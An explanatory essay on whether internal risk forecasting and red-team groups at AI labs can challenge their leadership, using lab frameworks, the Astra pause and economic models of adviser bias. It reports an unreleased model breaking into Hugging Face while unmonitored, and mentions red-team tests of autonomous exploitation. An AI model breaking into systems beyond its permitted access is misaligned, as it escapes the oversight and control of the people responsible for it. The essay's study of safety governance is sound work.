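# Whether internal risk forecasting teams at AI labs can challenge their own leadership

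## What these teams do and what counts as a successful challenge

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people to work out how dangerous its own models are or soon will be. For example, they assess whether the next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into a power company's network without human direction. They report, through a manager or two, to the executives who decide when a model goes on sale, so part of their job is to give their own employer reasons to delay a release.

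An internal risk forecasting team is the group of employees who estimate what coming models will be able to do, what harm could follow and when. Its sponsor is the executive or body that funds it, appoints its head and receives its reports. Sponsor dependence means that the people a team may have to contradict control its jobs, budget or access to models. Employees are ordinarily in this position. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, an undated job advertisement, offered $325,000 and equity to someone who would explain to colleagues why and when an expensive precaution is worth the money. The equity would give that person a financial stake in the company paying for the precaution.

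### Forecasting, evaluation and red teaming

Forecasting deals with models that do not exist yet. OpenAI (2023) explained in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, that forecasts create lead time for safety and security work. For example, if a model is four months away and needs a monitoring system that takes six months to build, a test of the finished model would come too late to have the system ready. Forecasters also write threat models, which describe step by step how a particular harm could happen and what a model would have to contribute.

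A capability evaluation tests whether an existing model can do something dangerous, such as attack computer systems unaided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand that signals possible danger. If the company wants more evidence, it orders a "deep dive", which can mean laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests and give it the best available software tools, because a determined attacker would look for the same setup. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, states that passing some of these tests does not establish that a model has reached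 the dangerous level. Deciding whether it has therefore takes judgment, and a team and its leadership can reach different conclusions from the same scores.

A red team is a group of people assigned to find faults in a plan, system or judgment. A red team testing a model tries to get past its safeguards or push it into harmful behavior. One reviewing a launch plan or a forecast looks for the assumption that will fail. In practice, red teaming overlaps with evaluation. OpenAI counts red teaming by human experts among its deep dives, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does a lot of capability testing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes a project in which the team had Claude, the company's own model, scan the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them by itself.

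The difference between forecasting and evaluation mattered at OpenAI in 2026, when an unreleased model it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no monitoring was running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A lab has to decide how closely to watch a test before it has any results, so it bases that decision on a forecast, even if nobody writes the forecast down.

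### The teams and the policies they work under

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a company has said it will act. A safety framework is a company's published policy on thresholds, safeguards and who makes the decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it lists is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities arrive before the safeguards do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, a Critical model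 can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal.

From 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness team did this work. It evaluated models, forecast risks and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither the Financial Times nor OpenAI disputes that separate senior people are now responsible for biological and cyber risk.

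Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Since March 2026 it has been part of the Anthropic Institute, a unit under co-founder Jack Clark that is also starting work on forecasting AI progress. Anthropic set up the Institute mainly to tell the outside world what the company is learning. The Institute's findings are also meant to inform how the company acts, but Anthropic did not mention any power over launches in its announcement.

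Members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in 2024 that a frontier safety group within the team builds and runs dangerous-capability tests for the company's Frontier Safety Framework. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can.

### How far a warning can get

A challenge is a warning or recommendation that goes against what leadership plans or prefers. Even a careful report that a model is safe to ship is not a challenge if executives already want to ship it. Teams raise challenges through escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority by a set route and within a set time. Some companies also have a dissent channel, where employees can formally record disagreement and are entitled to an answer.

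What happens next can go more or less far, and it helps to have names for the stages:

1. Heard: someone who could change the plan receives the warning while the plan is still open.
2. Recorded: the warning goes on file, with a date and a name.
3. Answered: the person who decides replies in writing, with reasons.
4. Terms changed: the launch or training run goes ahead, but later, or for fewer users, or with more protection.
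5. Stopped: it does not go ahead.

A warning can skip stages, since one phone call from a trusted researcher may stop a launch without leaving a written record. A warning can also be recorded but not acted on. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach its advisory group, and to give employees who ask a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This record is useful because an executive cannot later deny having been told. But The Next Web observed that a company with a central risk team may end up storing its warnings there and doing nothing about them.

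The effect of a team's warning depends partly on whether the team can only advise, can place a hold, or can veto. Leadership is free to ignore advice. A hold delays a launch or training run until leadership has answered the team's concern, but leadership still makes the decision. A veto blocks the launch unless the team agrees or a body above both the team and the executives, such as the board, overrules it. People often confuse holds with vetoes, but they make different people responsible for the decision. An executive facing a hold must explain why the concern is mistaken or tolerable, and is then responsible for the result. If the team has a veto, that responsibility shifts to the team, which will be blamed for every delay that turns out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes an advisory role, since leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations.

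### The test

A challenge succeeded if leadership had planned one thing, the team advised another, and the outcome moved toward the team's advice even though this had some downside for the company.

The definition requires a prior plan because without one there is nothing to measure movement from, and a company could count every precaution it already intended to take as a victory for its safety staff. It requires contrary advice from the team because the change may otherwise have come from a lawyer, a customer or a news story. The company must also give up something, such as money, time, computing power or a feature, because executives can easily agree to changes that require no sacrifice. An executive's agreement to add a paragraph to a safety report, for example, is little evidence that the team can influence leadership. "Moved toward" allows for partial success because teams seldom get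 everything they ask for, and a month's delay may be most of what they needed.

OpenAI's Astra model is a useful test case. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It paused all internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity.

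Constantin reported that one kind of training was paused for about two weeks and that new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill wherever it runs. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the environments in which it trains and tests models. On the list of stages, Astra belongs at "terms changed" because the model came out less than four weeks after the first announcement, with stronger safeguards than it would otherwise have had.

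Outsiders cannot tell whether the Astra pause was a successful challenge, because OpenAI has not said who recommended it or whether any executive wanted to continue. The Hugging Face breach had already brought letters from members of Congress and the attention of a British regulator, so leadership may already have preferred caution. If so, the staff who ran the evaluations did their jobs well without challenging anyone. The pause is good evidence that a test result can slow a launch at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that a team there can overrule an executive.

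The test misses any influence a team has before a plan is proposed. If executives know that a respected team will object to a plan, they may never propose it, which leaves no success to count. The strongest teams could therefore score worst. Because the test measures only influence, it also counts a challenge as successful when the team's advice was wrong.

An override, meaning a decision by leadership to go ahead against a recommendation, is not in itself a failure. Warnings about AI models rest on uncertain tests, and some companies lean toward false alarms on purpose. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Further testing confirmed the suspicion about Astra, but under a rule like that some suspicions will turn out to be unfounded, and an executive who says so beforehand, in writing and with evidence, may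 be doing the job properly. An override should be judged by the reasons given at the time and by who else got to see them. A company that has gone years without an override also deserves some suspicion, because its team may have learned to recommend only what leadership will accept.

### Why the public record misleads

Companies announce the warnings they heeded, but they have little reason to publish the recommendations they turned down. The Astra post is one such announcement, and in it OpenAI also described how it had strengthened safeguards in June 2025 as its models neared the High threshold for biology.

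Departing staff give the opposite kind of account. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covers the resignation of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Such a resignation shows that a senior person had lost confidence, but outsiders cannot apply the test without knowing which plan Leike opposed, what the advice was and how leadership replied. Confidentiality agreements further limit what outsiders can learn. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* examines a June 2024 open letter from eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. In the accompanying press coverage, one organizer, Daniel Kokotajlo, made the only specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in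 its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, which may be why they gave so little detail, so the lack of detail does not prove that their case was weak.

Some corrections go unreported because the people involved don't think of them as challenges. For example, a researcher tells a product manager that a feature is unsafe, and the manager drops it. Ignored warnings also go unreported when the predicted harm doesn't happen.

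Uneven publicity can badly distort a count of successful challenges. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that staff make 100 challenges and half succeed. If 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures become public, an outsider sees 5 successes and 15 failures, and concludes that teams win a quarter of the time. If the two rates are swapped, the outsider sees 15 successes and 5 failures, and concludes that teams win three quarters of the time, even though the real success rate is still half. Since nobody knows the real rates of publicity, collecting more anecdotes does not correct the distortion.

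A case is stronger evidence when documents written before anyone knew the consequences show the plan, the advice and the outcome separately. Such documents tend to become public through lawsuits and official inquiries, or decades later when an institution opens its files. The AI companies are young, and most of their files are not yet public.

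## How dependence on a sponsor changes what a team reports

Few company records are public, so economic theory is the best guide to how dependence affects an adviser. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled mathematically what happens when an adviser knows more than the person deciding and wants something slightly different. Their results show which way an arrangement pushes people, including honest people, but not how often staff at an AI company hold back. Some of the results count against the view that more independence is always better.

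### What silence is worth

Suppose one new AI model in five is dangerous. An independent team flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the team flags 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones. An executive who receives a flag should put the chance of danger at 160 in 240, or 67%. The 760 unflagged models include 40 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger without a flag is about 5%.

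An equally skilled team that depends on the executive for its budget might suppress half its flags. It would then flag 80 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, so a flagged model would still have a 67% chance of being dangerous. But 120 of the 880 models it didn't flag would also be dangerous, so an unflagged model would have a 14% chance of being dangerous.

In symbols, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models the team would flag, *f* the share of safe models it would flag, and *s* the share of flags it suppresses. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

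P(danger after a flag) = p(1 − s)d / [p(1 − s)d + (1 − p)(1 − s)f]

P(danger after silence) = p[1 − (1 − s)d] / {p[1 − (1 − s)d] + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − s)f]}

The factor (1 − s) cancels out of the first formula but not the second, so suppression doesn't change how often a flag is correct, but it does change the risk when there is no flag. An auditor who checked only past alarms would find both teams right two times in three and might conclude that they were equally trustworthy. To see the difference, the auditor would need the test results for models that nobody flagged. An executive who wrongly believes the dependent team is independent will think an unflagged model carries a 5% risk when the risk is actually 14%.

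All this assumes that suppression does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. That could be wrong in either direction. A team might mostly drop weak warnings to preserve its credibility with leadership for strong ones, in which case the warnings it does report would be more reliable. Or the pressure might be heaviest where the danger is real, because those warnings would hurt the company most, in which case both warnings and silence would be less informative.

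A sponsor can also push a team toward alarm. A team that gets more staff whenever it finds something frightening has a reason to find more. Suppose a team works like the independent one but also flags half the models that the independent team would leave unflagged. It now flags 180 dangerous models and 440 safe ones. An unflagged model still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but the chance for a flagged model falls to 29%, so it is sensible for executives to discount the team's next warning.

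| Team's behavior | Dangerous models flagged (of 200) | Safe models flagged (of 800) | Danger after a flag | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every flag | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| Suppresses half its flags at random | 80 | 40 | 67% | 14% |
| Suppresses a quarter of its correct flags and three quarters of its false ones | 120 | 20 | 86% | 9% |
| Suppresses three quarters of its correct flags and a quarter of its false ones | 40 | 60 | 40% | 18% |
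| Turns half its silences into flags | 180 | 440 | 29% | 5% |

### Vague reports

Besides flagging a risk or staying silent, a team can be vague. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out when an adviser has reason to be. They studied cheap talk, which economists define as statements that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot check. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts this with evidence that an adviser can withhold but cannot fake. At an AI company, a forecast about next year's model is close to cheap talk, while a test score is closer to hard evidence because someone else can rerun the test.

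Let the true level of danger be a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the team knows *x*. Leadership picks a level of caution *y* and wants it to equal *x*, while the team wants it to equal *x* + *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *y* and the level it wants, which is (y − x)² for leadership and (y − x − b)² for the team. The gap *b* can come from conscience, fear of blame or an interest in a bigger budget.

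The team can credibly report a range for *x*, but not its exact value. If leadership took exact numbers at face value, the team would add *b* to each of them. Leadership would learn to subtract it, the team would add more, and the numbers would no longer convey *x*. When the team reports a range, leadership chooses its midpoint. For the team to have no reason to misreport, it must be indifferent between the midpoints of two neighboring ranges when *x* falls exactly on their border. Each range must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1.

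If b = 1/20, a small disagreement, the expression comes to 0.6 with three ranges, which is allowed, and 1.2 with four, which is too high. So the team has at most three messages. The lowest range has width 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the cuts fall at 0.13 and 0.47. Leadership responds with a caution level of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

The top message covers everything from 0.47 to 1, so a team slightly more cautious than its leadership cannot convey the difference between a serious danger and an extreme one, which is where leadership most needs detail. The three messages still remove about four fifths of leadership's average squared error. At b = 1/4, communication removes none of it. Two ranges would make the expression exactly 1, and it must be below 1, so only one message remains and leadership chooses 0.5 whatever the team says. The tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* computes the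 ranges for other sizes of disagreement. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

Leadership knows the team's slant and allows for it, so it is not misled, but it gets less precise information. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that the decider does better as the two sides' preferences get closer, which is an argument for a team that shares its leadership's aims. But *b* measures the gap between the team's preferences and those of a particular reader. A team whose members' careers depend on pleasing the executives may have little reason to be vague with them and a lot of reason to be vague with the board.

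A report can also be vague because of what the team chose to investigate. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed the set-up so that the adviser has to pay for information. The adviser then reports everything she knows, but investigates less closely. If a forecasting team behaved this way, a search for suppressed reports would find nothing, because the team never ran the test that would have given an exact answer.

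### Agreeing with the boss

In cheap talk the adviser cares about the decision, but Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that reports can be distorted even when the adviser has no stake in it. The distortion comes from how managers judge work they cannot check. In the economist Robin Hanson's restatement of the argument, *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know some number *X*, for example how many months remain before a model can attack computer systems unaided. An employee produces an estimate *S*, which is more accurate the harder the employee works. The boss has a rougher estimate *B*. If nobody will learn the true *X* before the pay review, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close *S* is to *B*.

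This encourages effort, since careful work brings *S* closer to *X*, and *B* is scattered around *X* too. But it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks. Suppose pay falls as (r − B)² grows, where *r* is the employee's report. The best report is then the employee's best guess at *B*. An employee who has no idea of the boss's opinion would make the same guess for *B* as for *X*, so the report is honest. Now suppose the tests point to 12 months and the employee knows that the boss believes in 24. An honest forecaster might move a little toward 24, in case the boss knows something, but one who wants the highest pay would report 24.

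Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) disputes this, showing that well-designed contracts can, in theory, get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. It is much less clear whether an AI company could write such a contract for forecasts of rare disasters.

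According to Nyman and Cummins's *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterward. Catastrophe forecasting at AI companies fits both conditions well, because executives tend to have firm views about where the technology is going, and a forecast of a disaster that safeguards may prevent can go unsettled for years. A forecast of the next model's score on a particular test is easier to protect, because within months it can be judged against the actual score rather than the boss's opinion.

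Hanson thinks the theory is incomplete, because a boss who wanted independent estimates would hide *B* until the last moment, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. One of Hanson's explanations is that bosses have their own bosses, who may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Hanson extends this to chief executives, who have to impress investors and customers. If Hanson is right, a safety team's agreement helps an executive impress other people, whether or not it contains any information. But a reader who replied to Hanson had seen employees disagree with management to look clever, and guessed that this was more common in engineering.

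### Overrides and effort

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how a subordinate can have real authority (effective control over what happens) while the boss has formal authority (the right to decide). A boss who knows little about a question will usually accept the proposal of a subordinate who knows a lot, even though the boss could reject it. A safety team that can only advise may therefore control some decisions in practice.

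The subordinate learns which option is best with probability *e*, at a cost g(e) in effort. The boss learns it independently with probability *E*. If the subordinate's preferred option goes ahead, the subordinate gains *v*. If the boss is informed and chooses, the subordinate gains βv on average, where β measures how well their interests agree. The subordinate's expected payoff is then

Eβv + (1 − E)ev − g(e)

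and the best level of effort satisfies (1 − E)v = g′(e), where g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The subordinate's own findings matter only when the boss has none, so the more often the boss decides alone, the less it pays to investigate. With v = 1 and g(e) = e², for instance, effort is (1 − E)/2. If the boss is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate finds the answer 40% of the time. Raise the boss's figure to 60%, and the subordinate's drops to 20%.

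An executive who often overrules a safety team may therefore cause it to find less, even if the executive is right each time. This result applies to open-ended searching, where nobody knows beforehand what the answer will look like. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with monitoring for known offenses such as embezzlement, where closer checking improves behavior. Checking that staff ran every required test is monitoring of this second kind, so leadership can do it without discouraging anyone.

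A subordinate can also have reason to withhold expertise from a boss. Suppose the subordinate has background knowledge that would make the boss's own inquiry easier. Sharing it raises *E*, the boss's chance of finding the answer, but the subordinate gains from that only if β, the degree to which their interests align, is greater than *e*, the subordinate's own chance of finding it. When their interests diverge and the subordinate is likely to find the answer anyway, the subordinate does better by withholding the knowledge.

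Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors and urgent decisions, but these may not have the same effect at an AI company with a launch date. In their theory, an uninformed boss who receives no proposal does nothing, whereas an uninformed executive with a launch already scheduled goes ahead with it. Urgency favors whoever benefits from the default, so it strengthens a safety team only if the default is to wait.

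Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict between their interests is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the subordinate usually makes the decision-maker worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. Launch decisions may well be such an exception, since a company's commercial interest and a safety team's brief can be far apart.

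### What independence costs

Making a forecasting team independent could reduce any distortion that dependence causes in its reports, but a team outside the company, or isolated within it, will often know less. The model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, and outsiders who had never seen it could hardly have forecast its behavior.

A risk forecasting team needs to see the models, the training plans and the launch schedule, and the sponsor controls all of these. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a fully independent team suppresses nothing but, without that access, catches only 50% of dangerous models while still flagging 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 100 dangerous ones and 80 safe ones. A flagged model then has a 56% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a 12% chance. For the dependent team that suppressed half its flags, these figures were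 67% and 14%. The independent team reports 20 more dangerous models per 1,000 but also raises 40 more false alarms, a small gain for complete honesty.

Independence can also make a team's forecasts less relevant. A team that does not know which decisions are coming may answer a question that leadership has already settled. It can also miss informal conversations in which engineers mention that something looks odd. Matsuno, who studies gatekeepers, mainly financial auditors, found that greater independence sometimes reduces communication between the gatekeeper and the manager under review. In Matsuno's analysis, an auditor works well by combining a veto with deliberately vague guidance, because exact guidance would show the manager how to game the audit. Engineers training a model could similarly game a safety team's tests if the team told them the pass marks.

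### Why an executive might want disagreement

A decision-maker can benefit from working with people who would have chosen differently. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a firm in which one person selects a project and another carries it out. If their preferences differ, the decision-maker has more reason to use objective information, because a choice that merely follows the decision-maker's own preferences will not persuade the person who has to do the work. Choices also become more credible for the same reason. The drawback is that people work less willingly on projects they dislike.

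*Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2005), an earlier paper by the same economists, looked for this effect in company data. It counted executives as independent if they had joined before the current chief executive, and found that firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. The pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because struggling firms hire a new chief executive who replaces the old team.

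Whether dissent survives depends partly on pay. In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar put a trader who picks investments opposite a risk manager who can refuse them. One asset is riskier and pays more when it succeeds. A public signal indicates which asset will succeed, and is right with probability θ. Let *g₁* and *g₂* be what the trader earns if the risky or the safer asset succeeds, and *h₁* and *h₂* what the risk manager earns. Neither of them loses anything if it fails. The risk manager approves a purchase when the expected reward exceeds a cost of capital, which varies. In the simplest case, where every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a trader who sees a signal for the safer asset will follow it if

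θ²h₂g₂ > (1 − θ)²h₁g₁

Suppose θ is 0.7 and the trader earns three times as much from a success with the risky asset. With no risk manager, the trader compares 0.7 × 1 with 0.3 × 3 and buys the risky asset against the signal. With a risk manager who earns the same from either success, the comparison becomes 0.49 against 0.27, and the trader picks the safer asset because the risk manager would probably refuse the risky one. But if the risk manager's rewards are also three to one, the risk manager can still refuse but has lost most of the motive to do so. The figures are then 0.49 against 0.81, and the trader goes back to the risky asset.

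The equity in OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeler raises a similar concern, though shares also lose value after a disaster. Landier and colleagues show that independence can also fail when traders can offer risk managers a good job later in exchange for leniency, and the danger grows as the trader's potential gain increases relative to the risk manager's. Safety researchers who hope to move to a better-funded research group are vulnerable to a similar offer, even if nobody states it.

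Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, give a different reason to hire an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker, because such an adviser will work harder to find evidence. In their theory, both want the decision to fit the facts and differ only in what they expect the facts to be. Investigating takes effort, and the adviser can hide findings but cannot falsify them.

Suppose the decider's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is μ. Both are equally uncertain, with variance σ₀², and evidence would reduce that to a smaller variance σ̃². Evidence moves each of them a fraction ρ of the way from their starting guess to the result, so afterward they are only (1 − ρ)μ apart. If everyone will see the result, the adviser's gain from finding it is

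(σ₀² − σ̃²) + [μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²]

The first part is the value of knowing more, which any adviser would share. The part in square brackets is the value of persuasion, which is zero for an adviser who already agrees. If σ₀² is 1 and the evidence is as noisy as the starting guesses, then ρ and σ̃² are both 1/2. An adviser who agrees then gains 0.5 from investigating, while one whose guess differs by 1 gains 1.25, two and a half times as much.

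When only the adviser sees the result, disagreement has a drawback, because the adviser will sometimes hide evidence that favors the decider's view. The decider expects this and treats silence as evidence against the adviser's view. If a forecaster well known for worrying reports nothing, an executive can reasonably feel somewhat safer. Knowing this, the forecaster has even more reason to look for evidence. Che and Kartik prove that, when the difference of opinion is small enough, the decider gains more from the extra effort than they lose from the hidden evidence. The decider should therefore prefer an adviser who disagrees at least slightly to one who agrees completely.

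They do not find the same benefit when the two sides want different things. An adviser who wants more caution whatever the facts does not expect evidence to win the decider over, so the hope of persuading the decider gives them no reason to investigate. They still have some extra reason to investigate because the decider is suspicious of silence, but when the difference in aims is slight, this may not make up for the evidence they hide. An executive who expects dangerous capabilities to arrive late could gain from hiring a forecaster who expects them early and would accept being wrong. Someone who would oppose the launch whatever the evidence is less useful as a forecaster, though possibly useful in other roles.

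Che and Kartik also disagree with Aghion and Tirole about delegation. They argue that letting the adviser make the decision can reduce the adviser's effort, because the adviser no longer has anyone to persuade. If so, a team that only advises may investigate more energetically than one with the final say. But the argument assumes that the decision-maker can't tie the adviser's pay to what the adviser reports, and an executive who controls salaries and promotions can do that quite easily. A forecaster hired for disagreeing with the executive would then have an incentive to start agreeing, as Prendergast describes.

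## In-house forecasts and what leaders do with them

A forecaster has less reason to copy the boss if someone will later check both their forecasts against what happened. Checking requires a question with a definite answer, a written probability and a scoring rule. Companies have long forecast sales and deadlines, and a few have estimated larger dangers, such as tsunamis and climate change. Their forecasts were often good, but leaders used them inconsistently.

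### From a question to a decision

A team starts with a question that somebody can settle, such as "By July 1, will any model we have trained take over the test network in at least five of ten attempts, without human help?" Anyone with the logs can check the answer. "Will our next model be dangerous at hacking?" doesn't work, because two honest people could look at the same model in a year and disagree. Whoever writes the question should also name a judge and decide beforehand what happens if the company stops using the test.

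Each forecaster then writes down a probability before hearing anyone else's. A chief who also gives a number should keep it sealed until the others are in, so that nobody can copy it. The simplest way to combine the numbers is to average them.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

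Brier score = (f − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose a team says there is a 70% chance that a model will pass the hacking test by July, its chief says 20%, and the model passes. The team scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and the chief scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If the model had failed, the team would have scored 0.49 and the chief 0.04.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

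p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term is zero only if *q* equals *p*. A team member who believes 70% but reports 45% to please the chief makes the expected score worse by 0.0625. Of course, this only deters people whose standing depends more on the score than on the chief's good opinion.

Under the same rule, the average of a 70% and a 20% forecast is 45%, which scores 0.30 if the event happens, while the two separate forecasts average a worse 0.37. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can score much worse than the best individual forecast. Averaging also hides disagreement, so a leader who sees only "45%" won't learn that the team said 70%.

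The result of a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Even if the team's 70% is right, the chief will get the better score three times in ten. Over ten unrelated questions with the same disagreement, the chief would still have the better total score about 5% of the time. Rare disasters are much harder to score. Suppose the team puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 5%, the chief puts it at 1%, and the team is right. There is a 60% chance that nothing happens for ten years, in which case the chief will have the better score every year. A company that relied on scores alone would then conclude that its safety staff were alarmists. It is better to score people on events that come sooner and more often, such as test results and near misses, and to treat a good record on those as some evidence of good judgment about the disaster.

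The last step is to give the forecast to whoever must make the decision. Suppose delaying a launch costs $50 million and would certainly prevent a breach costing $400 million. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 50/400, or 12.5%. The team, which puts the chance at 70%, and the chief, who puts it at 20%, should then both want to delay, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If delay costs $150 million, the threshold rises to 37.5%, and the decision depends on whose estimate they use. A forecast is therefore most useful when leadership has said in advance how high a probability would change its mind.

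Forecasts are also hard to score when leadership acts on them. If the team forecasts a 70% chance of a breach, leadership delays the launch, and no breach follows, the team gets a bad score for a useful warning. The standard remedy is to ask a conditional question, such as how likely a breach is if the company launches without new monitoring. If the company adds the monitoring, the question is void and goes unscored. This is fair to the forecasters, but it means their track record includes only the warnings that leadership overrode.

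### How accurate the forecasts were

A prediction market collects, combines and scores forecasts all at once. Employees trade a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.70 can be read as a 70% probability. Anyone who thinks the contract is priced too low can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) provides the best evidence on such markets inside companies, using data from Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials. An earlier working paper (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) named the third firm as Koch Industries and described how each market ran. Google let every employee trade on the company's quarterly goals, such as how many people would be using Gmail by a certain date. Traders used play money, which became tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter.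 Ford restricted its markets to staff with relevant expertise and asked about weekly sales and which new car features a focus group would like. Koch picked 58 employees to forecast commodity prices, economic statistics and political events, and 57 took part, with only their reputations at stake.

| Company | Period | Traders | Alternative forecast | Market's squared error compared with the alternative |
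|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (demand for products) | 2005–2007 | 1,465 | Ranges set with help from product managers | 27% lower |
| Ford (weekly sales) | 2010 | 902 | Official expert forecast | 26% lower |
| Koch (economic statistics) | 2008–2013 | 57 | Ranges or midpoints set by an expert | 8–9% lower |

The Ford comparison is the most demanding because the company planned production around its expert's forecast. It also has the least data, with only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would appear about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The Google and Koch results are statistically stronger, but the experts there were only helping to set up the market and may not have tried very hard.

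The markets' main fault was optimism. At Google, traders overpriced good outcomes by roughly 10 percentage points, and by about 24 points on whether a project would finish on time. They underpriced good outcomes on questions about outside news. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. Prices of good outcomes also rose by 3 or 4 points after a 2% rise in Google's share price, which seems to reflect mood more than strategy. Koch's markets covered only events outside the company and showed almost no optimistic bias.

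Google's employees were most wrong about questions concerning their own projects, and AI safety staff face the same kind of question when asked "Will the new monitoring be ready before launch?" The bias faded over about two and a half years, as better traders bet against it and weaker ones dropped out, but an AI company whose models change every few months may not have that long.

For decades, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) compared projections that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. In a conference summary of the work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) reported that the projections were at least as skillful as those of academic and government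 models. The company's scientists also correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable. They worked for an oil company, so dependence on a sponsor doesn't always spoil a forecast.

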